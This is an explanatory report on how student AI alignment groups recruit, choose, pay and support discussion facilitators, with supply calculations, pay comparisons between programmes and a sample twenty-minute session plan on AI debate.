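# Recruiting, training and supporting discussion facilitators for student AI alignment groups

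## What a facilitator does and why the work often falls to recent participants

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. At many universities, students first learn about it through a student alignment group, a campus club whose student leaders, the organisers, run an introductory fellowship. The fellowship is a programme of about six to ten weekly readings and discussions, usually unpaid and not for credit. Organisers divide each term's new participants, the intake, into groups of five to ten (many programmes say "cohort" or "section"). Each group meets weekly with a facilitator, who leads the discussion by asking questions and managing turns rather than lecturing. Very often this is a near-peer facilitator, a student who took the same programme a term earlier.

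MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), a student group, runs a programme of this kind. According to its *Get Involved* page, about ten participants at a time meet for eight weeks in autumn 2026, with two facilitators, a free dinner and no work between meetings. The summer version is online, with around six participants and one facilitator. MAIA's spring curriculum, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), covers attribution graphs (a way of tracing the computation inside a language model) one week before tort law and export controls. Few people know both subjects well, so even a facilitator with research experience will spend some weeks outside their own field.

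### One weekly meeting

The facilitator starts by rereading the week's texts, looking up any definitions they are unsure of and sketching a session plan, a timed list of activities and questions for the meeting. Some larger programmes write the plan centrally. In March 2024, BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit founded by organisers of the first such course, told its facilitators to copy activities from a *Template Session Plan* into their group's shared document just before the session, because staff kept improving the plans during the course.

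On many campuses, participants do the reading during the meeting. *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups*, a guide by organisers at Harvard and MIT, describes how to teach AGI Safety Fundamentals, a widely used introductory curriculum, this way in eight two-hour meetings. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) Participants eat when they arrive. At the Harvard AI Safety Team's early meetings, on Mondays from 5:30 to 7:30, silent reading took up about half the time, and dinner and discussion took the rest.

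The facilitator hands out the first text, which usually takes no more than twenty minutes, and participants read it silently. Slower readers need about 50% more time than faster ones, so the facilitator keeps further readings on hand for those who finish early and decides whether to wait for the last person. Participants then discuss whatever confused them in the text, while the facilitator asks questions from the session plan, draws in people who have not spoken and steers tangents back to the text. A discussion that runs over leaves less time for the next reading, and the Harvard and MIT organisers advised facilitators to feel comfortable cutting discussion off. They also thought it was sometimes worth skipping a reading when the discussion was going very well, and left that decision to the facilitator. Reading and discussion alternate for two hours, and there is no homework.

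Where participants read at home, the meeting is shorter and the facilitator has more discussion to manage. A typical ninety-minute plan gives five minutes to arrivals, ten to an icebreaker, thirty to discussion, five to a break and another thirty to an exercise and any discussion that follows from it. The facilitator also has to find out who has done the work. At the University of Buenos Aires, most participants read the texts but almost nobody did the exercises, so the organisers began splitting the group at the start of each session. People who had finished the material went straight to open questions while the rest got a short summary.

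For summer 2025, Harvard's organisers advertised two-hour in-person meetings, with the reading done during the meeting, and one-hour online meetings with about an hour of reading beforehand (*Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online*). Several campus programmes now include reading time in their meetings. AI Safety UCI, at the University of California, Irvine, mixes reading and discussion in meetings of an hour and a half to two hours, and BAIST (2026), the group at Brown University, aims for an hour of each. AI Safety USC, at the University of Southern California, leaves open whether its groups read during their one- or two-hour meetings or only discuss.

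Organisers who have tried having participants read during the session tend to like it. At a 2024 workshop, nine organisers agreed that readings belonged in the session and two disagreed, although many student alignment groups, perhaps most, still set them as homework. Supporters argued that people skim at home and discuss a text better when they have just read it. The Harvard organisers used take-home readings in spring 2022 and thought that comprehension and discussion both improved after they switched. But the participants and curriculum also changed between the two terms, and nobody tested what either group had understood. Reading in the session probably also helps near-peer facilitators, because it gives them twenty minutes to reread the text before the discussion.

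### Facilitating, lecturing, tutoring and organising

In *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application*, Richard Ngo, the researcher who compiled the curriculum, separated facilitating from lecturing, in which one person does most of the talking. Groups of four to six would meet a facilitator for ninety minutes a week, except in an opening "week 0", when participants would attend a lecture and do live exercises instead.

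A tutor has to know the answers to explain material and correct mistakes, but in theory a facilitator does not. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Guidance on being a facilitator* tells people who lead similar fellowships on effective altruism (a movement concerned with how to do the most good) that they need not have settled their own views on a topic or feel comfortable teaching it. It says they should know the week's key points, have a rough idea of where the conversation should go, and have thought about which tangents to avoid.

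In practice, facilitators sometimes have to teach. If half of a group of beginners has misread a paper, the facilitator will have to spend five minutes explaining it, whether or not they understand it well enough. Much of the disagreement over who should facilitate is about how often this happens. An organiser who thinks the job is managing whose turn it is to speak will be content with a friendly second-year student who finished the course in December, while one who expects a good deal of explaining will want a researcher.

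Organisers handle the administrative work of publicity, admissions, rooms, dinner and money. Outside support goes largely to them. Kairos, a nonprofit founded in 2024, provides most of the help that student alignment groups receive, and its Pathfinder Fellowship is for organisers. When Kairos announced the fellowship in July 2025, it offered $500 in start-up money per group, further funding against a budget, regular calls with an experienced organiser and access to a library of articles on running a group. A facilitator on a large campus may never do any administrative work, but the founder of a new group is likely to both organise and facilitate. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for students willing to found new groups, lists as one deterrent that founders must trust their own knowledge enough to lead, usually alone.

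### How the model began

The model grew out of problems in a reading group on technical papers, which in 2020 was the only regular alignment activity in Cambridge, England. Beginners could not follow the discussion and did not come back, while experienced members kept explaining the same basic concepts. That November Ngo, then a doctoral student at the university, offered to put together a structured introduction.

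EA Cambridge, the local effective altruism organisation, first ran the course for people who could go on to teach it. Ten leaders of local AI safety groups from around the world signed up. From January to March 2021, Ngo and another alignment researcher, Evan Hubinger, each led five of them through seven weeks of discussion to prepare them to facilitate later rounds. These trainees already ran their own groups and learned from facilitators who had done research in the subject, advantages that near-peer facilitators today often lack. When each term's participants teach the next, students end up several steps removed from any researcher, and the shared reading list is the main check on what gets lost along the way.

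The lead organiser expected about 50 applications for the summer 2021 round and received more than 250. EA Cambridge accepted 168 participants and found 28 facilitators, five of whom led two groups each, for a total of 33 groups of about five people. The pilot had only ten participants, so at least 18 of the facilitators had not taken part in it. All 28 had read about AI safety before, but by the organisers' rough sorting, 24 had no doctoral-level background in machine learning. The supply of facilitators limited how many applicants EA Cambridge could admit, and the organisers expected a shortage of people with relevant expertise to limit the following round too, even with a stipend on offer.

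Two researchers can reasonably spend seven weeks with ten people who will go on to teach others, but staffing 33 groups the same way would have taken close to 33 researchers, and the field had few to spare. Student organisers who took up the curriculum faced the same problem on a smaller scale. *AI Safety University Groups*, an early appeal for more such groups, recommended that students run the course on campus or, if they lacked the time or experience, publicise a virtual programme that someone else facilitated.

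### How many student alignment groups there are

By 2024 there were about 70 student alignment groups, up from almost none a few years before. In autumn 2025 the Pathfinder Fellowship supported 65 organisers at 51 universities in 11 countries, by Kairos's count. Kairos (2026) reported that the fellowship had grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100. In its *Head of Groups* job advertisement, which had a September 2026 deadline, Kairos put the network at nearly 100 student alignment groups, with $9.5 million to support them over two years.

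These figures count organisers and campuses, not facilitators, and the organisation that supplied them was recruiting staff and announcing new funding when it gave the latest ones. A single student programme can need many facilitators. One enrolled 130 people in 13 weekly groups in one semester. There is also plenty of room for more programmes, since in July 2026 the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds, found student alignment groups at only 37 of the top 100 universities in the United States. A newly founded group has no former participants to recruit as facilitators.

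### The supply arithmetic

Suppose an intake has N participants in groups of g, with one facilitator to each group. It needs N/g facilitators. If a share r of the participants finish the programme, and a share f of those finishers go on to facilitate for one term, the intake produces f × r × N new facilitators. For the next intake to be as large as the last,

f × r × N ≥ N/g, and therefore f ≥ 1/(g × r).

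A big programme has no advantage over a small one in finding facilitators, because both need the same share of their finishers to return. With groups of eight and half the participants finishing, each group yields four finishers, and one of them has to come back and lead.

Observed figures are close to this. The Harvard and MIT organisers reported attrition of around 40%, so r was about 0.6, and with groups of eight roughly one finisher in five would have to facilitate. In the summer of 2021, about 120 of the 168 participants attended at least three quarters of the discussions. Counting those as finishers gives r = 0.71, but the groups had only five members, so 28% of finishers would have to facilitate. MIT now has two facilitators for ten participants, the same ratio as one for five, which at 40% attrition would require one finisher in three. Small groups and paired facilitators may well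 improve discussions, but both require more facilitators per participant.

The required share halves if each facilitator serves two terms, but it rises if intakes grow. When each intake is G times the size of the one before, f ≥ G/(g × r) if facilitators serve one term. If they serve two, f ≥ G²/(g × r × (1 + G)), because second-term facilitators come from an earlier, smaller intake. For groups of eight in which half the participants finish, the required shares are as follows.

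| Each facilitator serves | Intake stays the same size | Intake grows by half each term | Intake doubles each term |
|---|---|---|---|
| One term | 25% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Two terms | 12.5% | 22.5% | 33% |

Not everyone who finishes the programme would facilitate well, and some graduate or have no free evening. If the organisers would trust half of the finishers with a group, a programme that stays the same size and whose facilitators serve for one term needs half of those people to agree. A programme that doubles in size needs all of them, which leaves the organisers no choice about who facilitates.

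It may also be getting harder to keep facilitators for a second term. Kairos estimated in 2026 that the most promising people in its programmes now take five to nine months to start contributing to the field, rather than the one to three years it had once assumed. The estimate depends on Kairos's own judgement of who is promising and what counts as a contribution. But if it is roughly right, the students an organiser would most like to keep are the most likely to leave for a research programme or a job before they can lead a second group.

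The formula counts only finishers as facilitators, but some student alignment groups also bring in doctoral students as guests, so a smaller share has to come from within. Most campuses have few outside candidates, though, and organisers generally find graduate students hard to attract. Even MAIA, which is better placed than most, draws its facilitators from members with experience of safety research, and it expects applicants for membership to have completed the introductory course or something equivalent. Most organisers will continue to rely on recent participants as long as they keep discussion groups small and programmes growing.

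It is harder to tell what participants lose when a recent participant leads their group. A student who finished in December and starts facilitating in February knows the readings but little beyond them, and sooner or later someone will raise an objection that the student cannot answer. Perhaps that matters little, because the readings provide the content and the facilitator only has to keep people discussing them. Skill at running a discussion may matter more than knowledge of the subject, or it may be of little use without that knowledge. It also matters whether either can be taught in the few weeks, at most, that the organiser has between terms.

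## What recruitment notices and group reports show about who is chosen

Organisers disagree about how much a facilitator needs to know. Some look for an expert who has done research or professional work in the subject, while others take a willing student from the last intake. Recruitment notices and annual reports are good evidence of what organisers want and what they pay, but weak evidence of whether participants learn more with an expert, because organisers seldom run both kinds of group side by side and test what people understood.

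### Looking for experts

In autumn 2022, all but one of the facilitators of the Harvard and MIT groups' reading groups had done research on the topic. Most were doctoral students, and some had finished doctorates or worked as full-time researchers. The organisers had confirmed most of them over the summer and thought this was partly why they found such good people. They believed that the facilitators' experience improved discussions and made the programme more credible.

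In *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups*, two organisers listed facilitator quality alongside smooth operations, a high admissions bar and printed readings as things that seemed to matter. They may well be right about facilitators, but the group also had more than a dozen organisers each putting in over ten hours a week, and many participants still dropped out. Few campuses could match that staffing. One Harvard organiser told a counterpart at another university that most people who finished the introductory fellowship had no chance to facilitate, because the group already had more qualified facilitators than it needed.

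BlueDot Impact now sets a similar standard for its online courses. According to its *Facilitate our courses*, applicants need knowledge "well beyond our curriculum" and experience of research, governance or building up the field. It helps if they have published writing on AI safety or if others ask for their opinion. BlueDot does not want people who prefer lecturing or who see the work as easy extra income.

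BlueDot used to ask for much less. For the round that began in January 2022, Cambridge EA, the group from which BlueDot grew, wanted facilitators who were excited and knowledgeable about the subject, but they needed to know only about half of the readings or concepts well enough to summarise them. It offered to train anyone who had never led a discussion. Later, on its course site AI Safety Fundamentals, BlueDot required familiarity with the curriculum and some previous work in a related area, such as machine learning, public policy or corporate governance. Research on AI safety was an advantage but not a requirement, so a machine learning engineer who had done the reading could have led a group, which is probably no longer the case.

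The standard is higher partly because the job has grown. BlueDot now expects facilitators to spot talented participants and introduce them to people in the field. A student who finished the course last term could hardly do that, even if they ran discussions well. The higher standard is therefore weak evidence of how much knowledge someone needs to lead a discussion of the readings. BlueDot also has $73.5 million in funding, so it can pay for people a student club could not attract.

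BlueDot Impact applies much the same standard to official groups that other people run locally. The leader must have facilitated for BlueDot Impact before or know the field deeply, and receives its normal rate of pay (BlueDot Impact, 2026). A student society can still use the curriculum for an independent version, and BlueDot Impact offers grants for a venue, snacks or a stipend (*Running versions of our courses 2026*, 2026).

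The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, is less strict about what counts as experience. Facilitators for its course AI Safety, Ethics and Society need "significant prior engagement with AI safety", but taking part in a student group can count. Previous teaching is helpful but not essential. A student who finished an introductory fellowship and stayed active in the club for a year might well qualify.

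### Recruiting from the last intake

AI Safety Collab, a programme that many local groups run jointly, recruits much more widely. Its plans for spring 2025 listed a "peer facilitation model" with groups of five to ten. For the summer 2025 round, ENAIS, the European network behind the programme, hoped that each local group would provide enough facilitators for its own participants, but it pooled them so that a group with none could still take part. For the following round, Lili and Dennis (2025), in *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter*, asked local organisers to "identify or invite potential facilitators" and promised training.

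Pooling helps new campus groups, which have no former participants to call on. A new group can also start with a facilitator who does not feel ready, as one student did in Christchurch, New Zealand. The student ran an eight-week course from BlueDot's materials for about nine people a week, most of them studying computer science. The student was glad to have gone ahead, and advised others that they would learn from teaching and could draw on the group's combined knowledge. This is the facilitator's own account, and the participants may have seen it differently. Nobody better qualified had come forward, so without this student there would probably have been no course in Christchurch.

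Established student alignment groups tend to look for more than willingness in facilitators. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative ran 16 groups of six to eight in 2024–25. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv advised choosing facilitators for their knowledge of AI safety and their affability, which participants there had told them were the most useful traits. They also thought it worth paying a stipend to attract qualified people. At MIT, MAIA promised participants in spring 2026 small sections led by "experienced TAs" (teaching assistants), but did not specify what they were experienced in.

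How much knowledge is enough also depends on the programme. A doctoral student in computer science led a coding course for the student alignment group at the University of British Columbia (UBC). He told the group's founders, Lucy and Josh, that his background had helped a great deal with answering questions, but that anyone who had completed the exercises and knew the programming tools well should be able to do the job. This is roughly the near-peer standard, which he himself exceeded. However, facilitators can work through the solutions to coding exercises in advance, which they can't do for a discussion of whether advanced AI will seek power.

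A facilitator recruited from the last intake may also be less experienced than the participants. In autumn 2025, Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative accepted about 58 people onto its technical fellowship. Only 18 were undergraduates, and the rest were master's students, doctoral students and people who were not students. An undergraduate who finished the fellowship in spring would be leading people with more technical training and perhaps a decade more work experience. Organisers who recruit near-peers can reduce the problem by grouping participants by background, as UBC did with rough levels of technical knowledge, and by having their one or two doctoral students lead the most advanced group.

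### Choosing between applicants

BlueDot used to ask prospective facilitators how much of the course content they were "familiar with", to screen out people who knew very little. Jones (2024), in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, reported that the question confused every applicant BlueDot interviewed about the form and did little to help staff evaluate applicants. BlueDot deleted the question. "Familiar" could mean having skimmed a paper or being able to defend its argument, so a careful applicant might claim less than a careless one. Asking applicants to explain one of the readings in a paragraph would probably reveal more.

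BlueDot tested applicants' facilitation directly when it recruited teaching fellows, who each lead five to ten groups on a part-time or full-time contract. BlueDot Impact's *Teaching Fellow, AI Alignment* describes a form that took less than twenty minutes, then a half-hour interview in which applicants led a practice session with the interviewers as participants. An advertisement for the June 2024 round, BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment Teaching Fellow*, listed a forty-minute interview and a reference check. The Center for AI Safety also holds a half-hour live interview, after an application that takes about half an hour.

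A practice session, unlike a form, lets interviewers see whether the applicant asks questions or lectures, and whether they notice the person who has said nothing. An interviewer can also play someone who has misunderstood the reading, or who raises an objection the applicant has never heard. But half an hour is short, and interviewers who know the subject imitate beginners poorly, because real beginners' confusions are harder to predict. BlueDot did not report how well these interviews predicted the quality of later sessions.

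It did publish figures for participants, and these give some reason to distrust written applications. *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) compared applicants whom staff had rated "strong yes" with the others on the course. Facilitators later picked out 11% of the first group as especially promising, against 5% of the rest. But the highly rated applicants were about as likely as everyone else to submit a good project (14% against 12%) and to attend nearly every session (28% against 30%). If staff could not predict participants' attendance from their applications, they may not do much better with facilitators. A facilitator's absence is also a bigger problem, because it leaves a whole group without a leader.

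Georgia Tech's organisers test reliability more directly when they recruit people for operational work. They give candidates a two-week trial to see how quickly they reply, whether they finish tasks and how they get on with the team, because they think interviews don't reveal these things very well. Student groups could assess potential facilitators in a similar way with almost no extra work, because by the end of a fellowship the organisers or their facilitators have spent six to ten meetings with everyone who finished. They know who prepared, who listened and who could explain a confusing paper to another participant. Outside programmes don't have that much information about their applicants, so this partly makes up for a student group having fewer candidates to choose from.

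### What a facilitator costs

BlueDot pays facilitators $250 a session, which is $50 an hour for the three hours of preparation and two of discussion it assumes. Facilitator pay for a six-session course is therefore $1,500 per group. That is $250 per participant in a group of six, the smallest BlueDot runs, and $150 in a group of ten, the largest. If only half of a group of eight finish, the cost is $375 per finisher. Optional mentoring calls with standout participants, at $50 each for up to four people, can add up to $200 per group.

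The table compares the pay four programmes have offered for leading one group. The comparison uses an assumed group size of eight participants, which is about the size BlueDot Impact gives for its own groups.

| Programme | What a facilitator needed | Pay for one group | Pay per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge EA, early 2022 | Knowledge of about half the readings | £800 | £100 |
| AI Safety Fundamentals | Knowledge of the curriculum and related work | £1,180 | £148 |
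| AI Safety, Ethics and Society, late 2025 | Significant involvement in AI safety, which could be in a student group | $1,500 | $188 |
| BlueDot Impact, current six-session course | Knowledge well beyond the curriculum and direct experience | $1,500 | $188 |

The programmes differ in length, so hourly rates vary more than total payments. The Center for AI Safety pays $1,500 for about five hours a week over twelve weeks, or roughly $25 an hour, which is half of BlueDot's current rate. Cambridge EA paid £800 for about four hours a week over eight weeks, or £25 an hour. BlueDot previously paid £80 a week for what it expected to be five hours' work, or £16 an hour, but it calculated from earlier facilitators' reports that they had actually earned £27 to £40 an hour. The facilitators either needed less preparation than BlueDot had allowed for or did less than it wanted.

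Many student groups and volunteer programmes do not pay facilitators for their time. When asked whether AI Safety Collab would pay facilitators in winter 2026, ENAIS replied that it did not have the funding. The Christchurch organiser spent about 150 hours on the course, or some 17 hours for each regular participant. That included preparing slides and organising everything else. The doctoral student who led UBC's coding course would otherwise have worked as a teaching assistant.

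Student groups may be better able to afford a paid facilitator than their organisers assume. The UBC group spent most of its budget on food, at 10 to 13 Canadian dollars a meal. Dinner for eight people at all seven meetings of its introductory programme would cost 560 to 728 Canadian dollars, a fair part of what Cambridge EA once paid a facilitator. I would not suggest cancelling dinner, because the UBC group's founders thought it might explain why so many people kept coming.

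### Fewer groups or more participants

If good facilitators are scarce, organisers can run fewer groups so that each has a good facilitator. The Center for AI Safety tells applicants that great facilitators "make the difference between an outstanding experience and an average one". EA Cambridge found in summer 2021 that a few groups dwindled to nothing while others thrived, and it planned better vetting and training in response. But the groups also differed in how well their members were matched and how many time zones they spanned, so weak facilitators may not have been the main reason some groups failed.

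The difference between facilitators has to be large for this argument to work. Suppose that an organiser can run n groups with experts, or a larger number m with near-peers, all of the same size. If participants gain an average of E with an expert and P with a near-peer, the smaller programme does more good only when

n × E > m × P, or E/P > m/n.

Four expert-led groups would produce more total benefit than eight near-peer groups only if participants gained more than twice as much from an expert. An organiser who has four experts can usually have them lead four groups and have near-peers lead four more. The extra groups are worth running if their participants gain more than they would without a place. Some would find another course, but not all. In early 2025, BlueDot was accepting only 28% of applicants to its alignment course.

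The extra groups could still do harm if their facilitators cannot explain the reading. After two hours of this, students may conclude that the subject itself is confused, and tell their friends. Georgia Tech's organisers warn that people lose interest after a chaotic meeting or when promised food does not arrive. But most of the problems they describe come from bad organisation, which a careful second-year student can avoid as well as a researcher can.

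BlueDot's figures suggest that organisers cannot tell which applicants would benefit most from a place, which makes turning people away more of a problem. A quarter of the people on its March 2024 course had applications that staff rated "neutral", and rejecting them all would have lost a fifth of the participants whom Jones later counted as strong. These figures overstate how well the ratings worked, because Jones counted anyone with a "strong yes" application as a strong participant, whatever they did on the course. Georgia Tech's organisers also found selection very noisy, and now recommend running more fellowships for that reason. In autumn 2025 they accepted about 58 of 150 applicants for the technical fellowship and lacked the capacity to take several excellent ones.

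BlueDot used teaching fellows, who each led several groups, to try to improve facilitation without cutting the number of groups. BlueDot said that people who led several groups gave participants a better experience and gave staff more useful comments on the curriculum. Practice could explain this, since someone who leads the same session five times in a week should get better at it. But people who volunteer for several groups may also be keener or more able to begin with. The number of facilitators had usually limited how many people BlueDot could admit, and Jones reported that teaching fellows had increased the number of places.

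A campus with one suitable doctoral student could do the same on a small scale. At BlueDot's current rates, which fall to $150 a session for every group after the first, three groups of eight would cost $550 a week, or $3,300 for six weeks. That is about $138 per participant, compared with $188 if three people led one group each. But the student would spend six hours a week in discussions alone, and researchers often lack time most of all. UBC's doctoral student thought that safety researchers should generally do research rather than facilitate, unless they could give up a Saturday without harming their work.

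Programmes that aim to teach very large numbers of students cannot rely on experts. Lens Academy, a free online course about the risks of superintelligent AI, has no admissions process and aims for a marginal cost of under $10 per student. A group of ten would then have less than $100 for the whole course, which would not cover half of one session at BlueDot's rate. Volunteers therefore lead its weekly groups, and an AI tutor helps students work through the concepts between meetings. The tutor could lower the standard that facilitators have to meet, because participants would arrive with fewer basic confusions. Lens Academy's first trial had only 20 students, too few to show whether volunteers are good enough.

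Organisers can find facilitators in large numbers. The organisers of the *Better Futures Fellowship*, a course on how to improve the long-term future, report 173 trained facilitators and more than 1,000 participants over 11 rounds of AI safety courses, or about one facilitator for every six participants. These figures don't show how good the facilitators were. Still, the case for running fewer groups looks weak unless near-peer groups put people off. An organiser with a few experts would do better to assign them the participants who are hardest to teach and let near-peers take the rest.

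### Finding the next facilitators

Facilitators graduate and organisers have to replace them, whatever standard they set for choosing them. At UBC, 32 people joined the introductory programme in its first term, in four groups of about eight. To run four groups again with new facilitators, the organisers would have needed four of those people to come back and lead, but only one wanted to. Applications fell by more than half in the second term, so there were only two groups to staff. The shortage still left nobody to lead a course on AI governance, so the organisers ran a drop-in policy reading group instead, which drew about five people a week.

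Georgia Tech has done better, but with few people to spare. Yixiong and Parv estimated that more than 90% of their organisers and engaged members had come through the fellowship, but that fewer than 20% of participants became engaged members. With 16 groups of six to eight people in a year, the fellowship would produce at most 25 new engaged members. If each facilitator led one group and all came from that year's intake, at least 16 of the 25 would have to facilitate, and the club would also want many of them for research projects and events.

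The way student groups advertise may add to the difficulty. A former organiser of Oxford's AI safety student group recalled that the group had set out to attract technically able students interested in research, and had succeeded. When it needed new leaders, most of the candidates were badly organised and thought research was more interesting and prestigious than running a group. The organiser had taken the job largely because nobody else seemed likely to. Facilitator roles may be easier to fill, since facilitating is more like research than booking rooms is, but UBC's experience suggests that organisers should not count on volunteers.

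A very high standard for facilitators can make succession even harder. In autumn 2022 the Harvard and MIT groups had so many researchers available that members who had finished the fellowship could rarely facilitate, and the organisers later felt they had given engaged members too little to do. Leading a group is one of the few responsible jobs a club can give someone after a single term, and it helps the organisers see who might run the club later. They lose this chance to identify successors if doctoral students lead every group.

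UBC's founders advise approaching the most engaged participants individually, well before the end of the year, and having everyone on the team write down how their job works. Georgia Tech's organisers also recommend handover documents, and they pair each new team member with an experienced one for a short conversation every week or two. Pairing would suit facilitators too. A participant who has finished the programme but is unsure about leading a group alone may agree to co-facilitate, as someone in Christchurch did for the second term.

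## What guides and operating records show about help before and during the term

Large programmes publish their facilitator guides and session plans, so even a new campus group has material to give its facilitators. The advice in these guides mostly records what experienced facilitators found useful. It is seldom based on comparisons between methods, so it is only as good as the reasons behind it.

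### Preparing for a meeting

A doctor who facilitates biosecurity groups wrote BlueDot Impact's guide for new facilitators. The author skims the session plan before opening the readings. A facilitator who knows the group will spend half an hour improving a proposal can look for its weak points while reading, and move faster through parts of the paper the plan does not use. The author takes notes on a personal copy of the plan, then moves the best quotations and open questions into the group's shared document. Participants add their own, so the meeting can start with comments already written.

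The author also writes answers to the session's exercises beforehand and refines them afterwards. A facilitator who does this can compare what participants say with their own answer and challenge it. Preparing answers is probably the most useful advice for a near-peer facilitator, who will discover what they do not understand while there is still time to ask someone. But a facilitator whose answer is wrong may correct a participant who was right. Student groups can check their answers against BlueDot's sample answers, which anyone can use and adapt, according to BlueDot Impact's *Running versions of our courses* (2026).

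In summer 2021, the 15 of EA Cambridge's 28 facilitators who answered its survey spent an average of 2.6 hours a week on the course outside meetings. They had read about two thirds of the core readings and 38% of the further readings before the course.

Where there is homework, participants need to prepare too. BlueDot's guide describes a facilitator who sends a reminder two days before each meeting and asks people which optional exercise they have chosen, so that they don't all prepare the same one. The facilitator used to let people who had not done the reading listen silently, but found that this still disrupted the meeting and that they often came unprepared again. They are now asked to join another group's session later. A campus whose two groups meet on the same evening cannot do this, which is another reason to include the reading in the meeting.

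### Running the discussion

The same BlueDot Impact guide gives a procedure for handling people who talk too long. After one or two minutes, the facilitator raises a hand to signal that the speaker has two more sentences or thirty seconds, whichever is shorter. If the speaker carries on, the facilitator briefly summarises the point and passes to someone else. The facilitator explains this at the first meeting, before anyone has talked too long, so that a raised hand later is less likely to embarrass anyone.

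Facilitators also need to avoid talking too much. A facilitator who replies to every comment takes half the turns, and participants begin to address the facilitator instead of one another. Asking who disagrees with the last speaker, or who can give an example, usually works better.

Most activities in BlueDot's *Template Session Plan* begin with three to eight minutes of silent writing. This gives slower thinkers and people working in a second language time to form a view before the quickest person sets the direction. The facilitator can also read the notes as they appear in the shared document and invite a quiet participant to expand on something they wrote, which is an easier request than asking what they think. BlueDot's guide also recommends taking raised hands roughly in order but letting people who have not yet spoken go first.

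Participants then discuss their notes in pairs, which gives each person more time to speak. If everyone shares the time equally, an eight-minute discussion gives each person one minute in a group of eight, but four minutes in a pair. For a group of four, splitting into pairs only doubles each person's time. This may explain why participants in small groups wanted more discussion all together and those in larger groups wanted more time in pairs, a pattern Jones (2024) noticed in recordings and written feedback (*Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*). BlueDot changed its facilitator training to tell facilitators that they could adjust the plan accordingly.

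The facilitator should choose the pairs. In *I made an AI safety fellowship. What I wish I knew*, the student who ran the Christchurch course recalled that participants often stayed with people they already knew, which made them less willing to share views they were unsure of. For online sessions, BlueDot's guide describes visiting each breakout room briefly, with the microphone off, to check that the pair has started, and then returning to the most interesting conversations. On difficult technical topics, the session plans suggest moving people into threes if that lets the facilitator reach everyone who is stuck.

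Meeting plans often contain more than a group can finish. Feng's *AI, AGI, AI Safety* lists 85 minutes of activities for a student group's two-hour first meeting, plus another 50 minutes to use only if time permits. Marking activities as optional is sensible because a new facilitator can see in advance what to drop. After some participants told BlueDot that meetings felt rushed, its staff removed less important activities and reminded facilitators that the timings were only guidelines.

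### Activities and questions

In teach-swap-explain, each participant researches a different example before the meeting, such as an AI system doing something its designers had not intended. Participants then form pairs. One teaches their example for seven minutes without notes while the other asks questions, and then they swap. Back in the full group, a learner explains the example they were taught, and their teacher confirms or corrects the explanation. BlueDot's plan allows about twenty minutes for this last step, enough for two to four learners.

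The activity suits facilitators who know little, because participants do the explaining, and the one who researched and taught each example checks the learner's explanation of it. But if the teacher has misunderstood the example, the learner will repeat the mistake and the teacher will approve it, so the facilitator still needs to know the examples roughly. Jones reported that participants often named this activity among their favourites, partly because it gave them a reason to do the exercise. It went badly when some of them had not done the work properly.

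Voting needs less preparation. Participants spend five minutes marking how far they agree with statements such as "Good AIs will protect us from bad AIs", and BlueDot encourages them to go with their gut response. Pairs then look for a statement they disagreed on and work out which underlying belief explains the difference, before the whole group discusses it. The facilitator can quickly see where participants disagree, so there is no need to invent disagreements. If everyone votes the same way, there is little to discuss, so *Week 5*, a session plan on testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, advises groups to move on quickly to the next statement.

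BlueDot reuses a few such activities. After the following course, a couple of participants complained that the plans had become repetitive. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, decided to keep the activities because complaints were rare and they seemed to teach the concepts well. Repetition also helps new facilitators, who only have to learn to run each activity once.

In March 2024, Jones found that discussions seemed more productive when facilitators asked participants how they could improve a proposal. Asking only why a technique might be insufficient, or whether a proposal would be useful, seemed to work less well. This was a judgement by BlueDot's staff, not a measured comparison, but it is plausible. Participants can answer a question about usefulness with "yes, probably", but to improve a proposal they have to find something wrong with it and then suggest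 a fix.

A drawback of asking for improvements is that it assumes the proposal is worth improving. A participant who thinks the whole approach is hopeless has no natural way to say so, and a facilitator who asks only this question may miss some of the group's serious doubts. In BlueDot's own plan for a session on debate, a method of supervising AI systems, participants first suggest improvements and then discuss in pairs why their ideas might not work.

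### A twenty-minute example

In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a human judge decides which wins. The hope is that a judge who could not find a flaw alone will recognise it when the opponent points it out. BlueDot's *Template Session Plan* spends 25 minutes on the idea: five on a recap, four on individual thought, eight in pairs and eight as a whole group. The version below is shorter and adds a written question at the end.

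| Minutes | Activity | Question | What the facilitator listens or looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | One participant explains debate from memory | How could debate help a judge who knows less than the AI systems? | Whether the explanation covers why a false answer should lose |
| 3–6 | Everyone writes silently | How could you improve debate so that the judge is more likely to reach the right answer? | Two notes that suggest different changes |
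| 6–12 | Pairs compare ideas | Which change is better, and how would you test it? | Pairs with no test, or in which one person does all the talking |
| 12–19 | Whole group | What problem does this change solve, and what problem remains? | Whether speakers respond to the idea or just present their own |
| 19–20 | Everyone writes one sentence | What is still the biggest weakness of debate? | Doubts and misunderstandings to return to next week |

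Suppose the first participant says the two systems talk until they agree. The facilitator can ask what would stop them from agreeing on something false, which should lead someone to remember that each system is trying to beat the other. If nobody remembers within a minute, the facilitator should explain this, because the rest of the activity depends on it.

In the silent part, someone may suggest letting the judge ask questions. The facilitator's prepared answer might be that this helps when the judge has not understood an argument, but does little when both systems share a mistaken belief. Another participant may write "use smarter AIs". The facilitator can ask what this would let the judge see that they could not see before, rather than reject the suggestion. A smarter debater might find more flaws in its opponent's argument, but it might also defend a false answer better.

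The facilitator should also have a test ready in case no pair thinks of one. For example, two debaters could read a story that the judge has not read and argue over a question about it. The group could then ask whether judges answer correctly more often after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser.

If each person may speak for up to two minutes, only about four can contribute in the seven minutes of full discussion. It makes sense to begin with the people who wrote the two contrasting notes, particularly if they are usually quiet. Anyone who thinks debate cannot work can use the last question to write down why, and the facilitator has a week to think about it.

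### Correcting the plan

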